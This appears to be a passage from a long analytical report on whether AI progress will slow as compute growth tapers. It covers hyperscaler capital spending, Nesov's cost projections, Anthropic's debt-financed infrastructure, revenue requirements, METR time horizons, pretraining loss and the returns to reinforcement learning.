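| Total | $210 billion | +84% | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft grew much more slowly than the others and cut its forecast by $5 billion in October. This was because other companies delivered capacity late, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

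For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. That would be a rise of about 37 per cent, roughly half the recent pace of 70 per cent. To maintain that pace, they would have to spend about $1.24 trillion.

Oracle has already said when its capital spending will peak. *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent $55.7 billion in the financial year to May 2026, $5.7 billion more than it had forecast. Oracle expects the total to be $90–95 billion the following year. TMTPost's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元* puts Oracle's own net outlay at $70 billion of that, with customers' prepayments and timing differences making up the rest.

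Oracle expects its spending to peak in financial years 2027 and 2028, and it has limited new borrowing and share sales to $20 billion until 2030, according to *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026). From financial year 2029 it plans to fund its own growth as capital spending declines, according to *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (Reuters, 2026). Oracle (2026) still forecasts revenue growth of more than 35 per cent a year to 2030, so it isn't retreating from AI. But if the other four companies did the same, capital spending would level off at about the time expected under the scaling-window argument.

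### Nesov's projection to 2050

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* projects the cost of the computing systems that train leading models. The speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7.2×10¹⁸ | | 2×10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3×10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1×10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4×10²⁷ |
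| 2028 | Projected | 1.5×10²² | $140 billion | 5×10²⁸ |
| 2030 | Projected | | $770 billion | |

The speed of the leading system rises about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Better chips raise compute per dollar about 1.4-fold a year, and bigger budgets account for the rest. The cost of the leading system grows 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026, and Nesov extends that rate to get $140 billion for 2028 and $770 billion for 2030. He considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds and become a transformative commercial success.

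Once budgets stop growing, only the gain in compute per dollar is left, so growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as the one from 2022. Repeating that increase at the slower rate would take

ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

which is how Nesov arrives at about 2050.

Readers of the article raised two objections. One was that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, making data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that this could happen only once, and that even a 60 per cent cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The other was that Nesov should have started from chip production instead of budgets. The reader who raised it expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would end in about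 2045.

The date depends heavily on these assumptions. If budgets grew by 20 per cent a year instead of staying flat, the date would be about 2043. If compute grew nearly 1.9-fold a year, the most that the earlier count of lithography machines allows, it would be about 2040. So 2050 is best treated as the late end of a range. Even at the early end, the same progress from scaling would take twice as long as between 2022 and 2028.

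The system Nesov expected in 2026 arrived on time. He based it on the Stargate site at Abilene, which by November had about the capacity he expected. Oracle, which supplies the site to OpenAI, says Astra-6 was trained there. The size of that run is harder to confirm, since the largest run with a public estimate was still Grok 4, at about an eighth of Nesov's 4×10²⁷ FLOP.

The 2028 system looks less likely to arrive on time. It would have the computing power of 15 million H100s, more than three times the capacity planned for Fairwater Wisconsin, so a developer would have to link several sites. Missing Nesov's figure for that year, a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, wouldn't by itself show that scaling had reached a limit, because the figure is five times what the path to 2×10²⁹ FLOP requires by the end of 2028.

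Compute spending has grown faster than Nesov assumed, rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include research and serving customers, so they don't give the cost of any one training system, but they show that the labs had not run short of money by late 2026.

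### The lead-time model

Edelman and Ho, in their lead-time article for Epoch AI, predict that growth in compute will taper because investors will pay for only about a tenfold increase at a time. In theory, investors certain of the returns could pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. One economic model, which Edelman and Ho find dubious, implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI. In practice, investing on that scale would be ruinous if the returns fell short.

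Each round takes longer than the last because it requires a different kind of construction.

| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
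| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These waits are the basis for the extra year per tenfold increase. Each round has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up and move the projected date of OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to about 2035. The 2030 date assumes that OpenAI's compute keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate based on the rise in its yearly spending from about $6 billion to $13 billion.

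Results so far don't fit the model well. Under the model, OpenAI's growth should have started to fall below 2.2-fold a year, but its compute spending is growing threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029. That is earlier than under the original trend, which Edelman and Ho expected lead times to slow. Some lead times have also turned out shorter than they expected. They expected Meta's Hyperion site to be completed in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's more recent construction data put its completion in 2028.

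This is only a partial test, because spending in 2026 mostly pays for capacity that the labs ordered earlier, and because the longest waits in the table begin at about $300 billion. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and, if that rate grows fourfold each year, would not reach $300 billion until early 2028. If its spending is still growing that fast in 2029, the model will have been wrong about the longest waits.

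### When spending overtook cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business generates before any investment, and free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. Capital spending at the five companies was growing about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow only about 23 per cent, so Epoch AI projected that spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

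This almost certainly happened on schedule. Free cash flow for the quarter was negative at Amazon, Alphabet (minus $9.1 billion) and Meta. Meta generated $32.8 billion from its operations, and its capital spending was $34.9 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, but probably not by enough to offset the others. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest companies had $62 billion of free cash flow in the year to September 2026, down from $151 billion in the year to June. Their free cash flow was therefore $88 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. In the year to September 2025, the four averaged $52 billion a quarter. If the third quarter of that year was typical, their combined free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about minus $36 billion. Including Oracle would probably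 lower the total further, since its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in its last financial year.

One quarter can exaggerate the change. A European fine and inventory purchases for a new business selling its AI chips reduced Alphabet's cash flow that quarter. Over the full twelve months, the four companies still generated more cash than they spent.

The pressure on the companies' cash is likely to continue, however. In the Reuters figures that The Next Web cites, yearly capital spending at the five companies rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow rises by about $340 billion. That implies spending of about $950 billion in 2027. If spending reaches the $1.1 trillion in Vanguard's consensus, the companies will need another $150 billion.

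From now on, capital spending can keep growing faster than operating cash flow only if the companies use up their reserves or raise more money from outside. Amazon has already sold bonds. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June 2026, and Meta was reportedly considering a share sale too, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

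Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. Its evidence is that Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Other companies have since borrowed nearly $50 billion to build infrastructure that Anthropic will use.

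About $34.5 billion of this is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors lend to a company created for the purpose, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
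|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury rate plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The other $15.2 billion is for data centres at five sites, with a combined 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack will rent the buildings and provide them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75 per cent interest even with Google's support, so lenders still see substantial risk.

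The timing of these loans is a problem for the lead-time model. Investors arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and lent for the data centres before construction began. They didn't wait for one round of investment to pay off before funding the next. The $4.5 billion lent without Broadcom's support also shows that some investors will take on Anthropic's credit risk directly, though at a much higher interest rate.

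One set of deals can't show how much more the market would lend. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of capacity in the same way by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, this would take up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, it would back as much as $600 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus lists computing commitments of up to $750 billion, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

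The guarantees also concentrate the risk. Google supplies chips to Anthropic and guarantees its data-centre rent, so if Anthropic could not pay, Google would both lose a customer and owe money to lenders. Oracle has $664 billion of signed contracts it has yet to bill, but it relies heavily on OpenAI, which is still making losses. If the labs' revenue fell short of expectations, several of the companies now supporting the lending would get into difficulty together.

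Oracle may be an early example of a company affected by investors becoming less willing to finance spending. It had $125 billion of borrowings and $36 billion in cash, and its shares had fallen by about half from their peak. The shares rose by more than 10 per cent when it announced a limit on new financing. In November, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed for its contract with OpenAI. So a lack of finance hasn't stopped projects already under way, but it may restrict weaker companies' next projects well before it restricts those of Alphabet or Microsoft.

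### The revenue needed for the next tenfold steps

For spending to keep growing, AI companies must eventually earn enough to repay it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $105 billion in August 2026, with over $40 billion from OpenAI and about $65 billion from Anthropic. The combined figure tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

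Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, thinks revenue at this level is already about enough to pay for a $10 billion training run. Another hundredfold increase in scale would take trillions of dollars of investment. He thinks companies could afford this if AI revenue also reached the trillions, which he says could happen in one to three years on current trends. If combined revenue tripled each year, it would pass $1 trillion in about two years.

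Nesov's costs can be used to estimate the revenue a single lab would need. Suppose the lab pays for its training system over five years at 5.75 per cent interest, the rate on most of Anthropic's chip debt. Suppose also that this system is a third of the lab's compute, and that compute costs 60 per cent of its revenue, about as at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The lab's revenue then has to be about five times the yearly payment on the system.

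| Year | Compute relative to 2026 | Cost of the system | Yearly payment | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | $25 billion | $6 billion | $30 billion |
| 2028 | 14 | $140 billion | $33 billion | $165 billion |
| 2030 | About 170 | $770 billion | $182 billion | $910 billion |

On these assumptions, the next step of a little over tenfold is affordable. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year from July 2026 to mid-2028, far slower than it has been growing. To afford the 2030 system, Anthropic would have to nearly double its revenue every year for four years. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in even one year. OpenAI and Anthropic are both doing so, but they would have to keep doing so at $100 billion of revenue.

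The last column is only a rough guide. If the training system were half of the lab's compute, the revenue needed in 2030 would fall to about $600 billion. Nesov's costs may also be too low. Patel gives a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt for a data centre with current chips. At that rate, Abilene's 824 MW would cost about $41 billion, well above Nesov's range.

Lenders could also let spending run ahead of revenue for a while, as they did for Anthropic. But they would be relying on future growth, so a slowdown in revenue could quickly reduce investment, which is how the taper starts in the sceptical case. A combined run rate below about $200 billion in August 2027 would mean the two labs' revenue had stopped doubling, and would be an earlier warning than any fall in capital spending.

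### What a levelling-off would mean

The scaling-window argument is about compute, which can grow faster or slower than capital spending when prices change. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the four largest companies' capital spending grew 1.84-fold. The computing power of chips sold was growing about 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that a dollar bought about 36 per cent more compute than a year earlier, close to the usual improvement. The comparison is rough, because capital spending also covers buildings and ordinary servers, but it gives no sign that higher prices explain the rise in spending.

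Spending could become a less reliable guide to the growth of compute as chips become scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If factories could raise the supply of compute only 1.5-fold in 2029 while buyers spent 70 per cent more, each unit of compute would cost about 13 per cent more than the year before. Company accounts would show rapid growth even though factory capacity was already limiting the growth of compute. Conversely, if Nvidia gave up most of its margin, spending could stay flat for a year while the amount of compute bought kept growing. A 60 per cent fall in prices would let the same money buy 2.5 times as much compute, equal to a year's growth in chip sales at the current pace.

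The delay between capital spending and new compute also varies. In the third quarter, about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, which can start work within months. The rest went on data centres, which can take one to three years to build. If spending levelled off in 2028, the full effect on the supply of compute might therefore not appear until 2031. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capital spending for the year. These include energy and goods for resale, but a fall in new commitments would still be an earlier sign of changed plans than a fall in spending.

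A fall in share prices is weaker evidence. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13 per cent in a day after its third-quarter results, cutting its market value by about $500 billion, but the company left its 2026 forecast unchanged. Investors worried about slower growth in its search business as well as the cost of AI. A longer fall could matter more, because it makes raising money by selling shares more expensive and lenders more cautious.

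If investors pulled back, growth in compute would slow just as it would at a physical limit, but it could resume once they regained confidence. Idle chip factories and falling chip rental prices would be signs of such a retreat. In late 2026, rental prices had risen and Microsoft couldn't meet demand, which pointed to scarcity. If the four largest companies' spending in 2027 comes in well below $1.24 trillion, rental prices will help show whether they chose to buy less or couldn't get more.

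## Capability gained for each tenfold increase in compute

Chips and money matter to the scaling-window argument only if extra compute makes AI more capable. The size of that effect is hard to measure because compute has always grown alongside other inputs. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading developers had more compute every year, but also better algorithms and more researchers. A chart of test scores over those years would look much the same whether compute caused most of the improvement or very little of it.

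If training compute grows fourfold a year and time horizons double every seven months, as they did before 2024, then time horizons grow about sevenfold for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute could account for all of that growth, or algorithms could, in which case extra compute alone would add nothing. The trend fits both explanations equally well. Distinguishing them requires cases where only compute or only algorithms changed. Even these cases can mislead because, as *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) points out, some new methods may work only in very large systems.

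### From compute growth to time-horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues approach the problem through theory. In their model the time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and the algorithmic gain A. The growth rates of two multiplied quantities add together, so

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent.

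Dividing their equation for algorithmic progress by A gives

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

where E is the compute used for experiments. If A grows too fast, the bottom of the fraction outpaces the top and growth falls back. If A grows too slowly, growth speeds up. It settles where the two keep pace, at λ/β times the growth of E. At recent rates this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, then

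growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The proportionality holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did, because time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.454 and uses an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. On these estimates, if algorithms stay fixed, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If experiments also get ten times the compute, and there is time to develop the resulting algorithms, the horizon becomes nearly eight times as long.

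### The test on Llama and Qwen

The value of γ comes from models that differ in compute but share their algorithms. Meta trained the different sizes of Llama 3.1 in nearly the same way, and Alibaba did likewise with Qwen 2.5. Whitfill and colleagues plotted 30 points, each for one model on one test, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks. For Llama they also ran tasks from METR, the nonprofit that devised the time-horizon measure, though less carefully than METR usually does.

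If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit), but the largest models fell below the line.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. This raised the R² to 0.949. Some levelling off remained, and a curve that allows for diminishing returns fits better, with an R² of 0.972.

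The assumed compute slowdown delays AI that can do week-long tasks by two years if the trend is a straight line, but by seven if it curves, because each further gain then needs more compute than the last just as compute becomes harder to get.

Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive. It covers only two model families, both from 2024, and neither relied much on the reinforcement learning that has since transformed the leading models. Combined with METR's data, the estimate implies that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, close to Todd's threefold, but the 95 per cent range is wide, from about twofold to 37-fold.

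### A forecast based on OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate dates from OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years because models start further from the goal and make more of their progress after the slowdown.

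These dates already look too late, because the forecast started from the old seven-month doubling time. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. If time horizons double every four months from there, they will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027.

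Missing the 2033 date by six years would show that the historical ratio between growth in time horizons and growth in compute had changed. It would not refute the rule that the two grow in proportion, because compute growth would not yet have slowed. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, a seven-month doubling time means that the time horizon rises sevenfold for each tenfold increase in compute. With a four-month doubling time, it rises about 32-fold, so the gain from each tenfold increase in compute has grown since 2024.

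If γ were still 0.454, effective compute would have to grow nearly a hundredfold a year to produce a four-month doubling time. If training compute grew fourfold a year, improvements in algorithms would have to contribute the remaining factor of about 24. Either algorithms have improved much faster than before, or the slope measured on Llama and Qwen is too shallow for today's models.

### What would refute the assumption about research labour

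When Whitfill and colleagues relax their assumption that only experiments limit algorithmic progress, they give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so ordinary hiring makes little difference.

AI labour might contribute much more. On the same figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep time horizons on trend. No company could hire people that fast for long, but it could run more and better AI agents. The formula also assumes labour can replace experiments fairly easily, so the true requirement could be higher.

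The assumption would be wrong if time horizons kept growing at the same pace for two years after growth in research compute slowed, and no new method developed by humans explained it. It may already be failing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

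### Time horizons have outgrown their test

METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long successful attempts take. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its time horizon and always failed on another third.

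METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, so it cannot reliably measure the best models of 2026. At 80 per cent reliability, their time horizon was only about three hours in September, which is still within the measurable range. If that figure doubled every four months, it would also reach 16 hours by the summer of 2027.

The data are weakest for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Even after it added tasks, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of that size equals nearly five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, time horizons would fall short of the old trend by a factor of 2.8 after a year, so one year's data would barely be enough to reveal the slowdown.

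METR's researchers have since extended the test to tasks that would take people far longer, and published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR has found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, so forecasters who want to detect a slowdown should compare old and new models on the same set.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, describes AGI as having an infinite time horizon because it could finish tasks of any length. A time horizon that doubles at a regular rate always stays finite, so if AGI is coming, time horizons should at some point start to rise faster than the trend.

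### The Epoch Capabilities Index and FrontierMath

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. On METR's tasks, it found a speed-up of 40 per cent in October of that year, while Todd reports a fall in doubling time from seven months to four, which is a speed-up of 75 per cent. All these estimates show progress accelerating around the arrival of reasoning models, but they differ on the amount, so it is unwise to base a test of returns on any one measure.

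FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematical problems, shows how quickly a single benchmark can become useless. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve 25 per cent of the problems. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. But Todd acknowledges in his 80,000 Hours article that models had saturated the test by September 2026. That month GPT-6 Astra also saturated Tier 4, an even harder set.

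A forecast that is four years too slow is a reason not to assume that returns will fall. But FrontierMath can't measure those returns, because scores capped at 100 per cent have to level off however much extra compute helps. Epoch AI has replaced it with 50 unsolved research problems, of which AI had solved six by September. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI progress, because developers can check the answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning.

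### Long and poorly specified work

Sceptics expect the gains to be limited to tasks that can be checked automatically. METR's tasks have clear goals and need no background knowledge, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, long histories and vague instructions. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

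Todd replies that performance on messier tasks starts lower but improves at a similar rate. If so, AI will reach the same level on messy work, only later. If time horizons for messy work are a tenth as long as for tidy work and double every four months, messy work is about thirteen months behind. If slower compute growth lengthens the doubling time to eight months, the same gap takes more than two years to close. Sceptics could therefore be right that AGI won't arrive by about 2030, even if messy work doesn't limit AI permanently.

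The November update gave the sceptics some support. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those results come from a single moment, so measuring the rate of improvement would require repeating the exercise. If the leading labs' compute grows fourfold a year and METR's staff still find no useful designs at the end of 2028, a sixteenfold increase will have produced almost no improvement on that task.

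Evidence from workplaces points the other way but is less systematic. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's work was garbage after the first few sentences. By May, he said agents were doing in hours or days what had taken specialists with advanced degrees weeks or months.

### What text prediction shows about pretraining

Benchmarks test finished models. To isolate what pretraining contributes, developers measure its "loss", also called log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises that reinforcement learning plays no part in this measure.

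Labs rarely published loss figures until *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's record and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 in November 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute all at once. The long-run average is consistent with this explanation, since the loss fell by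 about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, less than twice the earlier rate.

The next few OpenAI models should help decide the question. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take the company under three months at the 2026 pace, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier pace.

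Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's figures. The table gives a selection from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
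| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic's curve has no break like the one in OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.027 a year up to mid-2024, paused, and then fell by about 0.023 a year between February 2025 and the release of Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The only sign of a faster fall comes from its unreleased models. An industry-wide jump in the returns to pretraining should have appeared at both companies.

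The measure has technical problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample was small and that a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have affected the results. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Newer models train on more code, so they might predict code better without being better in general.

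Ivanov tested a similar worry on 19 downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with equal loss, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. About half of the best models' progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. It made little difference whether loss was measured on code or on web text.

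### How much reinforcement learning buys

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the other half, but it may take a lot of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. One showed accuracy rising with reinforcement-learning compute, the other with the compute o1 used while answering. The second line was about twice as steep, so an improvement that took 100 times more compute for answering would have taken 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. Ord also drew on estimates that a thousandfold increase in compute for answering is worth roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, the usual step between GPT generations. On these figures, a whole generation's improvement from reinforcement learning alone would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

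Developers could multiply reinforcement learning compute many times over while the starting amounts were tiny. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on it for R1. Now that reinforcement learning takes up most of training compute, it can't grow much faster than total training compute, and at fourfold a year a millionfold increase takes ten years. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, therefore predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. As of September 2026, Todd still put the doubling time at four months, although METR's tasks had become too short to rule out a recent slowdown.

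Another doubt is whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to pick solutions they could already find, so its benefits would run out unless pretraining kept improving.

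Kaplan's figures show that models can still gain a lot of capability at the same level of pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about sixteen months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 16.6 ECI points a year. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was 15.5 points, and the gain from o1 to o3 was 6.5. This looks like diminishing returns, but OpenAI hasn't said how much compute either step took.

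The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, because no one would expect a base model to settle decades-old research problems in a few hundred guesses. But OpenAI dates its groundbreaking mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, so better pretraining also contributed. Most likely, each kind of training makes the other more productive. Ord's millionfold figure would then apply to reinforcement learning on an unchanging base, and would overstate the compute needed by developers who improve both.

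### Leading models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

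This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the dependence premise, that better models need ever larger training runs. It also complicates Todd's view that Mythos scored unusually high mainly because of a much larger pretraining run. But McCandlish said "most", so Mythos may be an exception.

The disclosure is less damaging to a broader version of the premise. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. A ceiling on chips would restrict a lab's total compute, and nobody has shown that a lab could stay at the frontier without increasing that total.

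This pattern is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' equations. If training runs stopped growing and only experiments grew fourfold a year, their figures would give a doubling time of about fourteen months, not four. So at Anthropic, either experiments contribute more than the equations imply, or something the equations leave out, such as AI labour, accounts for much of the progress.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

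A new family of models would give the most reliable measurement. Anthropic post-trained Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as one batch, each on a larger base model than the last. If it published the compute used for each, outsiders could repeat the Llama and Qwen test with 2026 methods. They would also need to know how much the smaller models had learned from larger models' outputs, since that would make extra compute look less useful than it is.

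Labs whose compute grew at different rates offer a rougher comparison. Compute spending is rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so if every tenfold increase gave the same capability gain, Anthropic should improve about a quarter faster. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, argues that Anthropic is improving faster, but for a different reason. Each lab's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A surge in compute can't easily explain OpenAI's change, because its research compute had grown fairly steadily since 2018. The adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning fits the timing better. If that was the cause, the higher return on compute would be a one-time increase.

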